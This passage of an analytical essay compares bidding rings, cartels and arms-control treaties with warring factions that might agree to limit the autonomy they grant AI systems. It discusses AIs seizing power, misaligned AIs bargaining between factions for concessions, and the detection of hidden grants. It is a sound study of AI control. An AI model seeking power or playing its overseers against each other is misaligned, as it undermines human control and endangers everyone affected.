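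A faction could offer these safer terms while its enemy offered autonomy, but it would often lose the AI's help. Suppose autonomy would raise the AI's chance of seizing power from 10 to 30 percent. The enemy's offer would then be worth 30 to the AI, twice as much as the fund. Even if the AI were certain of getting the fund, the two offers would only be equal. The AI would also get autonomy at once, while it would have to trust the other faction to pay the fund later. The faction offering the fund might still win over an AI that was too weak to use its autonomy or had little interest in power. With other AIs, the safer terms would work only if both factions withheld autonomy.

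The factions could make a better offer together. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* considers two parties bidding for an AI's help. Even if the AI could decide which party won, it could not demand everything, because the parties could make a deal with each other instead. If both factions paid into one fund under neutral trustees, the AI could expect its money whoever won. Each faction could also inspect the fund's accounts, which would be much easier than checking what permissions its enemy had given an AI.

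## What bidding rings and procurement cartels show

A joint fund would let two factions pay an AI without competing for it, but it would not pay either faction for holding back. Many commercial bidding rings do pay their members to hold back. Economists have compared rings that can make such payments with rings that cannot, and the difference affects who gets the goods, how much the members gain and how tempting it is to cheat.

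### How a ring decides who gets the goods

Suppose three collectors value a painting at 200, 180 and 130, and the seller won't accept less than 100. If they compete in an open auction, the bidding stops at about 180 and the keenest collector gains 20. If they form a ring, one of them can have the painting for 100, but they first have to agree on which one.

A strong cartel can choose its bidder by holding its own auction before the sale, as McAfee and McMillan showed. The collectors bid for the right to be the ring's only bidder. Suppose the collector who values the painting most, at 200, wins with an offer of 60. That collector buys the painting for 100, pays 30 to each of the other two and gains 40. The collector who values the painting at 180 has no reason to outbid this, because winning at 60 would bring a gain of only 20, while losing brings 30. All three do better than they would by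 competing, and the seller gets 80 less.

A weak cartel can't use money to find out who wants the painting most. If its members just told each other how much they valued it, each could name a huge figure at no cost. McAfee and McMillan concluded that such a cartel can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. In this example, all three collectors offer 100 and the seller picks one at random. Their expected gains total (100 + 80 + 30) ÷ 3 = 70, compared with 100 in the strong cartel, because the painting often goes to someone who wants it less.

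In *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, Graham and Marshall (1987) designed a *knockout*, an auction within the ring, that gives members a reason to bid honestly. An outside banker first pays each member a fixed sum, then collects sealed bids from them. Only the highest bidder competes in the real auction. If that member wins, he pays the seller the auction price and the banker the difference between that price and the ring's second-highest bid.

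Suppose the ring's two highest bids are 200 and 180, and an outsider drops out of the real auction at 120. The winner pays the seller 120 and the banker 60. The total is 180, as it would have been without a ring, but a third of it goes to the ring. The banker sets the fixed payments to break even on average. A winner's own bid doesn't affect how much he pays, so he gains nothing by misstating what the painting is worth to him.

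Graham and Marshall interviewed ring members and auctioneers, and found that real rings usually hold the knockout after the sale. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) reports that in 1919, when British law still allowed rings, 81 London booksellers bought the library of Ruxley Lodge for £3,161. They then held a knockout, bidding among themselves in four rounds, and shared the additional £10,292 it raised.

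### What enemies could pay each other

If warring factions copied the strong cartel, they would bid for the sole right to use the AI, and the winner would compensate the loser for having to fight without it. In the first section's payoff table, when only one faction grants a concession, its expected payoff rises from 50 to 72 and its enemy's falls from 50 to 18. The winner would gain 22 but have to pay the loser at least 32, so no price would suit both.

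Changing the numbers would not help. When two sides fight over a fixed prize, anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and the risk of catastrophe reduces their combined expected payoff. A faction that sells its enemy the right to the AI may lose the war as a result, whereas a collector who is outbid for a painting is no worse off than before the sale.

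As the second section showed, the leading side could still gain by paying a losing enemy to withhold a concession, if the payment didn't help that enemy fight. Enemies are therefore a weak cartel mostly because they have no safe way to pay each other. Food shipments, or money that a neutral bank held until the war ended, might make the cartel slightly stronger.

Payments also bring problems, as they did for a ring of 11 stamp dealers in New York that operated for at least 15 years, until July 1997. Asker studied a year of the ring's records, which investigators had collected and which covered 1,781 lots. Before each sale, members sent bids, called knockout bids, to a taxi driver whom the ring employed. The highest bidder won the right to the lot, and the driver or another agent usually bid for it at the auction, up to the amount of the winning knockout bid.

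On one lot at Sotheby's, four members bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 in the knockout, and the ring bought the lot for $6,750. The member who had bid $5,100 got nothing, because the lot had cost more than that. The ring then shared the gaps between the other bids:

| Gap | Amount | Winner keeps | $8,000 bidder gets | $7,500 bidder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction price to third bid | $750 | $375 | $187.50 | $187.50 |
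| Third bid to second bid | $500 | $250 | $250 | nothing |

The winner therefore paid the other two $625 in all. Under this rule, a higher bid earned a losing member a larger payment, so members had a reason to bid above what they thought the stamps were worth. One member said he took part for the payments, not for cheap stamps. In its early years the ring had expelled someone because the others thought he was interested only in the payments.

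Because the agent bid up to the winning knockout bid, the ring sometimes paid too much at the real auction. For lots on which two members had bid in the knockout, Asker estimated that the ring gained about $37 from reduced competition and lost about $10 by overbidding on the average lot it won. One member left in the late 1980s because he thought the ring's prices were inflated. A faction that received compensation for every concession it withheld would have a similar reason to exaggerate, and might prepare concessions it never meant to grant.

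### Why a weak cartel is easier to break

The evidence on weak cartels comes mostly from procurement auctions, where the bidders are sellers and the lowest bid wins. The ring keeps its bids high so that the buyer pays more. A firm with low costs is like a collector who badly wants a painting in an ordinary auction. A firm that secretly undercuts the ring is like a faction that secretly offers an AI more than the cap allows.

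In *Collusion and Optimal Reserve Prices in Repeated Procurement Auctions*, a US Federal Trade Commission paper, Thomas (2001) calculated how patient the members of each kind of cartel would have to be for their agreement to hold. In his model, the same firms bid for one contract after another. If one cheats, the others find out before the next contract, and all the firms compete from then on. A firm keeps to the agreement only if the profits it would lose later outweigh what it could make by cheating now.

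Suppose two firms' costs for each contract could be anything from zero to $1 million, and the buyer will pay up to $1 million. By Thomas's formulas, each firm earns on average about $167,000 per contract if they compete, $250,000 in a weak cartel, and about $333,000 in a strong one. A firm is most tempted to cheat when it is its turn to lose but its costs are almost zero, because it can undercut the ring slightly and make nearly $1 million at once.

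That firm gives up about $83,000 on each later contract if the cartel was weak and $167,000 if it was strong. If it valued later profits as much as present ones, its losses would equal its gain after 12 contracts in the weak cartel and six in the strong one, but firms usually value later profits less. The weak cartel holds only if each firm values profit from the next contract at least 92 percent as much as the same profit from the present one. The strong cartel needs only 86 percent.

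These thresholds assume an unsophisticated buyer. Thomas found that a buyer who chose its maximum price carefully could raise them to an average of about 98 percent for a weak cartel of two firms and 97 percent for a strong one. He concluded that a weak cartel facing such a buyer would fail if its members demanded an annual return of 15 percent or more on their investments. An AI that negotiated well would be more like this careful buyer. But many real cartels have lasted for years, and Thomas thought their customers might often have been unsophisticated.

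### Many milk contracts and one war

School milk auctions in Florida and Texas let economists compare the two kinds of cartel. In the 1980s, school boards in both states bought milk by sealed bid, and every bidder had to sign a statement that it had made no deal with the others. Dairies in both states had nevertheless agreed in advance who would win. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examined 1,351 contracts from Florida and 1,176 from the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

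The Florida dairies paid each other, and according to one indictment, they compensated a firm for submitting bids it meant to lose. The payments let them move contracts among themselves freely, and one firm's share of all contracts rose from 7 percent in 1984 to 39 percent in 1988. Cartel members kept only 35 percent of the contracts they had held the year before.

Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of payments in Texas, and the dairies there behaved like a weak cartel. The firm holding a contract won it again 79 percent of the time, and market shares stayed nearly constant. A firm that lost a contract typically gained another elsewhere. In 1985, for example, one firm gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one.

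The Texas dairies could have done almost as well as a strong cartel because they had so many contracts to divide. Pesendorfer showed this with a simple rule in which each firm ranks all the contracts and each contract goes to the firm that ranks it highest, with ties settled by a coin toss. A firm that exaggerates its interest in one contract has to rank another lower, so it has a reason to be honest even without payments between firms. With enough contracts, the firms earn nearly as much per contract under this rule as they would with payments. The Texas boards awarded about 136 contracts a year. If there is only one contract, the firms have nothing to rank and must choose the winner by chance.

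Two factions might try the same thing with concessions. One might want an AI to run its air defences without waiting for approval, and the other might want one to route its supply convoys. Each could accept the concession that mattered more to its enemy in return for the one it wanted. But Pesendorfer's result requires a firm's costs on one contract to be independent of its costs on the next. If a firm that has low costs on one contract has low costs on all of them, a hundred contracts are no easier to divide than one. Most concessions in a war serve the same purpose of winning it. Trading might work for concessions too small to decide the outcome, but a concession that could decide it would be like a single contract that both sides needed.

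The dairies also had much better information than the factions would. School boards opened the bids in public and announced the amount of each bid and who had made it, so the other dairies would know the same day if one had cheated. They could punish the cheater within weeks, because the boards held their auctions at different times between April and July.

### Equal offers and the AI's choice

When a weak cartel submits identical bids, the theory assumes that the seller picks a winner at random. Thomas points out that a customer can disrupt such a scheme by choosing between equal bids in some other way. An AI that received equal offers from two factions could choose the faction whose aims it preferred, or the one it expected to be careless later.

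A cap on offers therefore differs from a ban on using the AI, because under a cap one faction might still get all of the AI's help. Suppose the two sides agree to grant no concessions, but the AI helps faction B under ordinary supervision and raises its chance of victory from 50 to 70 percent without adding to the risk of catastrophe. Faction A's expected payoff then falls from 50 to 30. If A could win the AI over with a forbidden concession, with the effects shown in the first payoff table, its expected payoff would rise to 72. A would gain 42 by breaking the cap, compared with 22 when the AI favoured neither side, so the cap is harder to keep even though the AI has asked for nothing above it.

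This matters less if the AI can help both factions. A painting can go to only one collector, but copies of an AI could work for each faction at once. If the copies helped equally, the odds of victory would stay even. But the factions would have trouble confirming that, since neither could see what the AI was doing for its enemy.

Commercial rings often avoid the problem by deciding in advance who will win. A ring that takes turns sends only one serious bidder to each auction, so the seller has no real choice. Warring rivals can't take turns winning, but they could copy another common arrangement, in which each member keeps its existing suppliers and makes no offers to the other members' suppliers.

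In the 1980s, the owners of American baseball clubs agreed to limit what they offered players. Players with at least six years in the major leagues could become free agents when their contracts ended, so any club could hire them. Salaries rose quickly. In October 1985, the owners met in St Louis and heard that their clubs owed $40 million to $50 million to players who were no longer in the league. That winter, 29 of 33 free agents stayed with their old clubs, compared with 20 of 46 the year before (Beitler 2007, *The Empire Strikes Out*).

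Kirk Gibson of the Detroit Tigers was one of the best players available. The Kansas City Royals took him on a hunting trip to recruit him, but then told his agent that they did not want him. The agent heard much the same from every other club he contacted. *Moving Past Collusion in Major League Baseball* (Edelman, 2008) also describes the case of the catcher Steve Yeager. No club would sign him while he was a free agent, but after he re-signed with the Los Angeles Dodgers, the Seattle Mariners traded a pitcher for him.

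An arbitrator later found that clubs had bid only for players whose old clubs no longer wanted them. The clubs could easily follow this rule without paying each other, because each could keep its own players more cheaply in return for leaving the others' players alone. The rule was also easy to check, since everybody could see which club a player had joined.

Baseball is closer to war than milk or stamps are in one way, because only one club can win the championship. That gave the owners a reason to break their agreement that the dairies lacked, but they kept to it for three winters. The pitcher Jack Morris said that George Steinbrenner, who owned the New York Yankees, had wanted to hire him but finally told him that he couldn't. A defeated faction, however, might get no second chance and no share of later growth, whereas a club that missed the championship could try again the next year and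 still belonged to a business whose revenue grew from about $700 million in 1985 to $1 billion in 1988.

Factions that each had their own AI could adopt the baseball owners' rule and promise not to lure away the enemy's AI, a promise similar to the truce over deserters in 423 BC. No AI would then be choosing between two offers. But a faction could still grant more to its own AI, and it would have a reason to, because removing an approval requirement would get it more help from that AI. A baseball club had no such reason to overpay a player who could not leave.

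One player got around the owners' agreement by accepting less. In early 1987, the outfielder Andre Dawson let the Chicago Cubs fill in his salary. They wrote $500,000, less than half of what he had earned the year before, and he went on to win the league's award for most valuable player, according to thebaseballnerd's *The Phone That Never Rang*. The Los Angeles Times article *Arbitrator Rules Baseball Owners Guilty of Collusion* reports that only he and one other leading free agent changed clubs that winter, and that both took less than their old clubs had offered. A cap could not prevent the equivalent, because it limits only what the factions give. An AI could offer one side exceptional help in return for a concession that the cap allowed, and the other side would then face the same calculation as faction A above.

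### What ends cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies of cartels and found that cheating ended them only occasionally. Newcomers were a bigger problem, and so was the need to revise the agreement when conditions changed. Price wars often began as quarrels over how to revise it. The case for outbidding draws on Stigler's argument, which suggests instead that secret cheating is the main threat to a cartel.

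Cartels lasted about five years on average, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?*, but the durations fell into two groups, so the average describes few cartels well. The stamp dealers' ring lasted at least 15 years. The indictments suggest that the Florida milk cartel began as early as the late 1960s and the Texas one by 1975. But economists know most about cartels that ended up in court. Those that fell apart early may have left no records, and those that were never caught are also missing, so the five-year average could be too high or too low.

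Five years would be long enough for many purposes, since a cap on concessions would mainly have to last until the war ended. But conditions change faster in a war than in the market for school milk. Pesendorfer found that none of the three mergers during the Texas dairies' collusion disrupted their cartel. A faction that lost an army or gained an ally might demand a new cap within a month. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to survive if their organisation was flexible enough to deal with changing conditions. For two factions, that would mean being able to renegotiate while they fought.

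### Outsiders who never joined

Members of a bidding ring may all keep their agreement and still be outbid by someone outside it. Rings usually deal with serious competitors by inviting them to join. Graham and Marshall found that when two rings attended the same auction, they invariably merged. Similarly, the superpowers brought the main nuclear exporters into one group to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

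Some cartels can survive competition from outsiders. In both Florida and Texas, dairies that had not joined the cartel won about a fifth of the contracts, yet the cartels lasted for years. The baseball owners controlled nearly all of the demand for top players in America, but not abroad. In the winter of 1985, Donnie Moore, one of the best relief pitchers in the league, received only two offers, one from his own club and one from the Hankyu Braves in Japan.

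Two warring factions could not tolerate outside offers as easily as the dairies did. A milk cartel that loses one contract in five still profits from the other four. But if a neutral country gave an AI the control of data centres that both factions had refused it, the danger to them would be much the same as if one of them had granted it. The AI could also use the neutral country's offer to bargain with them.

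Outsiders can also expose a ring. The stamp ring collapsed after a dealer who did not belong to it alerted the authorities. Asker estimated that the ring's overbidding harmed other bidders at least as much as the ring harmed sellers, so outsiders had a motive to report it. Even when nobody complains, investigators can compare outsiders' bids with the ring's. In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Porter and Zona (1993) found that outsiders' bids for highway construction contracts reflected factors that affect their costs, such as how much other work they had on hand, while the ranking of the ring members' higher bids did not, because those bids were fake.

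A cap on concessions would give most outsiders the opposite motive. Neutral countries would also suffer in any catastrophe, so they would benefit if the cap held and would have reason to tell one faction if the other was cheating. The exceptions would be countries that hoped to get the AI's help for themselves.

### Courts, governments and AI companies

Prosecutors have broken up many commercial rings that might otherwise have lasted longer. Between 1988 and 1993, the US Justice Department filed 106 cases over school milk in 14 states, and the courts imposed $46 million in fines and sent 26 people to prison for an average of 180 days. The baseball owners' case went to arbitrators instead. Ten years earlier, the owners had demanded a contract clause barring players from bargaining together, because two star pitchers had done so in 1966. The clause also barred clubs from acting together, and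 the players' union used it to win three rulings against the owners. In 1990 the owners agreed to pay $280 million, or $10.77 million per club.

No court will punish two governments for agreeing to limit what they offer an AI, and no court will enforce the agreement. Courts don't enforce commercial cartels either, so a dairy could not sue another for breaking their agreement by bidding too low. Cartels that lasted had to rely on their members' own interest in continuing, and warring governments would have to do the same.

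Unlike warring governments, the cartels also had to hide their agreements. Pesendorfer suggests that a cartel may avoid payments because they add to the risk of prosecution, so some commercial cartels are weak by choice. The stamp dealers did their business through a taxi driver, and in their last years they made the ring less obvious by also using agents who knew nothing about it. Governments can publish their terms, hold meetings and appoint inspectors, so in this respect they should find it easier to maintain an agreement than a group of dairies did. However, they also have more to lose if a partner cheats, since the dairies risked only money and prison.

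AI companies have some of each group's problems. An agreement among them to slow down might protect the public, as an arms treaty can, but they are also competitors whose customers may want better products sooner. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, but not from holding the same opinion, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had made an agreement.

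The companies' leaders had already disagreed about how much antitrust law restricted them. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give companies guidance. If Anthropic and OpenAI had promised each other to keep their limits on military use in the dispute with the Pentagon, they might have exposed themselves to a lawsuit.

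On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

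Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that they would turn more to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The superpowers made a similar shift after they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, when they put more warheads on each missile.

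Altman, Brockman and Kaplan made these arguments in public, where competitors can learn, without meeting to negotiate, what limits the others might accept. That could help the companies coordinate limits. The subscribers had also complained about this kind of conduct in September.

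## Whether a hidden concession pays before it is found

A Texas dairy could learn that another had broken their agreement as soon as a school board opened the bids, but a faction might need months to learn that its enemy had let an AI fire without approval. If the enemy can win enough in those months, it benefits from cheating even though the other side will eventually find out.

### How patient the factions would have to be

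Suppose the factions face the choice in the first section's payoff table in every campaign of a long war, and each campaign is a new contest worth 100. Each faction withholds concessions as long as the other does. If either breaks the cap, both grant concessions in every later campaign.

A faction that keeps the cap gets 50 in each round. If it cheats, it gets 72 in the first round, while its enemy still keeps the cap, and 37.5 in every round after that. It gains 22 at once and loses 12.5 in each later round. With a discount factor of d, the later losses have a present value of 12.5 × d ÷ (1 − d). The cap holds if this is at least 22, so d must be at least (72 − 50) ÷ (72 − 37.5), or about 0.64.

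A chance that the war will end lowers the discount factor just as impatience does. Even perfectly patient factions could keep this cap only if the chance of the war ending in any one round were below about 36 percent.

A detection lag lets the cheating faction collect 72 more than once. If the enemy responds only after n rounds, the condition for the agreement to hold becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.64, which requires more patient factions and a war that is less likely to end soon.

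| Rounds of cheating before the enemy responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains the cap | Highest chance of the war ending in any round, if both sides are perfectly patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 5% |

The cap is easier to keep when the rivals fear catastrophe more. Under the first section's harsher payoffs, which count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, the threshold falls to (62 − 50) ÷ (62 − 12.5), or 0.24. Even a four-round lag raises it only to 0.70.

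All these figures count a catastrophe only in the round in which it happens. The factions then start the next round as usual, although a real catastrophe might leave them nothing to fight over. If a catastrophe scored zero and also eliminated every later round, a faction that cheated would risk its own future payoffs, and the first threshold in the table would fall from 0.64 to about 0.49.

### Crises and false alarms

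The stakes also change during a war. Suppose one round, perhaps the battle for a capital, is worth 200, and later rounds are worth 100 again. Cheating in that round brings an extra 44, but the punishment still takes away only 12.5 a round, so the threshold discount factor rises from 0.64 to 0.78. A faction with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep the cap in ordinary rounds but break it in this one.

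Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found this pattern in a model of firms that collude without a contract and see how strong demand is before they set their prices. A firm that undercuts the others gains more in a boom because the market is bigger, but its punishment is no greater because the competition that follows will take place under average conditions.

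In a boom, the firms in this model can keep their agreement by lowering their price enough that undercutting it is no longer worthwhile. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and open competition. Those firms stop colluding when demand is high.

Two factions could likewise loosen their cap in a crisis. They might let AI systems run air defences without approval for a month, so that each had less to gain by going further alone. But the AI systems would then be acting without approval when a mistake could do the most harm. Schelling's advice to choose simple limits such as "none" has a drawback here, because factions whose only options are a complete ban and no ban might abandon the ban in the first serious crisis.

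The commercial evidence for the theory is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the price of cement, which tended to fall when business was good. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in American manufacturing in either booms or recessions, although industries with high profit margins behaved more as the theory predicts. The theory also concerns temporary booms. If the stakes doubled in every later round too, the punishment and the temptation would both double, and the threshold would stay at 0.64. A war that keeps growing therefore threatens the cap less than a single decisive battle does.

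So far, each faction has known whether its enemy cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members can't be sure. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are selling. When the price drops, someone may have cheated, or customers may be buying less. If the price falls low enough, the firms compete for a while, even though they know that probably nobody cheated, because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored low prices. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even when every member is honest.

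A faction that suddenly loses ground would face the same problem, since its enemy might have freed an AI or might just have been lucky. Suppose bad luck has a 10 percent chance of looking like cheating in each round. If any suspicion ends the cap for good, the threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.71, and the cap has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten rounds even if both sides obey it.

A shorter punishment would let the factions return to the cap after a mistake, but a cheat has to lose more from it than the 22 gained by cheating. A cheat loses only 12.5 from one round of mutual granting. Two rounds would deter a faction with a discount factor of at least 0.92 if there were no false alarms, but they would also carry a 44 percent risk of catastrophe.

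### When there is no later round

A faction that cheats and wins the war doesn't have to face its rivals again, whereas a firm that undercuts its cartel has to face the other members next year. Suppose a cheat has some chance of permanently escaping retaliation and getting 72 in every later round, instead of the 37.5 it would get under retaliation. If that chance is higher than about 36 percent, it gains by cheating however much it values the future. In the first section's table, a lone grantor wins 72 percent of the time, which is well above that threshold, so if that victory decided the war, the threat of punishment would do very little to deter cheating.

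The most serious objection to relying on repeated play is that one side may benefit from a hidden concession before the other discovers it. This objection is strongest for the most important concessions. The other side has time to respond if the AI only helps its rival win a few more skirmishes, but it might have no time if the AI could end the war in a month.

The punishment is also dangerous to the faction that imposes it. When both factions grant concessions, the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent in each round, or 76 percent over five rounds. A faction that fears catastrophe enough would rather accept its enemy's advantage than double the danger by freeing its own AI. With the first section's risks, it makes this choice once it counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 130, but it stops being tempted to grant concessions alone only when it counts that loss as more than 220.

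Between those two figures, each side wants to grant a concession if the other holds back, but not if the other grants one too. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A faction in this position could cheat openly, since it would expect its frightened enemy to do nothing. Moderate fear of catastrophe could therefore undermine a cap that depends on retaliation, though greater fear would make retaliation unnecessary.

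### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much time rivals would have to respond to a secret breach of a different kind of agreement, a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Gan offers the calculation as a test that any such agreement must pass, including Plan A.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret project would catch up faster the later it began. It would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although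 neither country's AI had visibly changed. Gan calls the time left to act on a secret advance the *response window*.

The countries then play a game with the same structure as the factions' dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the advance within the response window, it restarts its programme and both get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.

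The same formula gave the factions' first threshold of 0.64. With the first section's payoffs, a game like Gan's would require a 64 percent chance of catching a defection in time, twice what the two countries need. At exactly 32 percent, a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three, but the countries comply because its expected payoff is no better than that of pausing.

Monitoring costs money, and a shorter window requires more of it. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. In the main example, an agreement is therefore possible only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The window stays that long until month 18.9.

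| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement is sustainable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable, so each country has more to lose by cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, when the scheduled restart is too close for a secret project to catch up before it. Plan A's pause would last five years.

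Rivals who are more alike have less time to detect cheating. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. If the two countries are equal in both computing power and capability, one that cheats pulls ahead immediately, so the agreement works only if a small lead is useless. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement is sustainable until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement is never sustainable.

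Gan also ran the game with the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race has about an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would do better to keep waiting even if the follower secretly advanced, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement is sustainable only until month 10.4.

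Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The model is also of a pause in development, not a cap on the autonomy of existing AI systems. A country that breaks the pause still has months of research to do, whereas a faction could remove an approval requirement in an afternoon. For a cap, the relevant delay is how long the AI would then take to gain a decisive advantage.

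The time a faction needs to benefit from a hidden concession would probably shrink too if the factions kept improving their AI systems while the cap held, because a more capable AI can do more with the same permission. An AI that needed six months to break an enemy's defences this year might need two next year, and inspections that were frequent enough at first would come too late. A cap that covered only permissions would therefore need tighter monitoring over time, or a limit on the AI systems' abilities as well.

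### Inspections that help the enemy

Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the risk from what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Their model has one state that might arm and another that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

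According to Coe and Vaynman, the two states could always reach a deal without this conflict, however tempting cheating was. The state that might arm could admit as many inspectors as its rival wanted.

With the first section's payoffs, each side can expect 37.5 without a cap and 50 with one. But suppose that inspectors who could catch faction A cheating would also learn where its command posts were, and that this raised B's chance of winning to 65 percent. A could then expect only 35 with the cap and would do better without it. If both sides exposed equally useful secrets, the advantages might cancel out, but a side with more to hide would still object.

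Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships because anyone could see one during the years it took to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which they could expand quickly from civilian resources and which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections because its officials feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it.

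Iraq's refusals had worse consequences. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to see the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam was mostly protecting himself, but American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A faction that kept inspectors away from its AI to protect its war plans could raise the same false suspicion.

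The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way around the problem for medium-range missiles. Satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the Americans at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". They later realised they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. Under a narrower plan, inspectors would watch a single factory, and a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the designs of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

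It would be hard to build a similar sensor for AI. Political scientists who study dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, look at how easily an outsider can tell those uses apart and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors who examine the technology will learn about much else as well. Nuclear plants are hard to tell apart by purpose, but they are isolated, so countries can let inspectors in without exposing much of their armed forces. AI has both problems, because the same model could plan deliveries or air raids, and an army might use it for almost everything.

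Governments might therefore find it easier to limit what AI systems do than what they can do. A rule that a person must approve each strike is one such limit, but the other side may see a violation only after the strike.

### A breach that lasted from 1972 to 1992

A government can break an agreement that has no inspections for years, as the Soviet Union did. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then expanded the work that the convention banned. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, reports 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

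Western governments had some warning. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and outsiders could not prove otherwise. The strongest evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes him as the first major defector from the programme.

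Soviet officials continued to cover up the biological weapons programme even after the United States and Britain protested, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Russian President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992 and banned it by decree, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

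Both detection and response were slow. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that American governments are typically reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the agreement, so they keep to its terms long after their opponents have stopped. Warring factions would be less reluctant to accuse each other, but a faction might still delay if its only response was to free its own AI.

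If each round lasted a year and a breach stayed hidden for 17 years, as the Soviet one largely did, the factions' discount factor would have to be at least 0.97 for a breach not to pay. But the Soviet breach did not decide the Cold War. The United States could still have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it could tolerate finding out late. A faction whose enemy had secretly freed an AI could tolerate the same delay only if it had another way to avoid defeat.

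### What a rival could see of each concession

The three concessions would leave different amounts of evidence. Control of a data centre is the easiest to see, but a faction could hide the handover from satellites by keeping its soldiers at the gate while giving the AI the passwords, the budget and control of the locks.

If an army lets AI systems act without approval, this shows in how it fights. If drones attack new targets within a second of finding them, or keep choosing targets after jamming has cut their radio links, a person probably isn't approving each attack. Engineers could also study the software of captured drones. But these clues appear only once the attacks have begun, and they can be disputed. An officer might have approved a whole category of targets the night before, and it's unclear whether the Shenzhen understanding would allow that.

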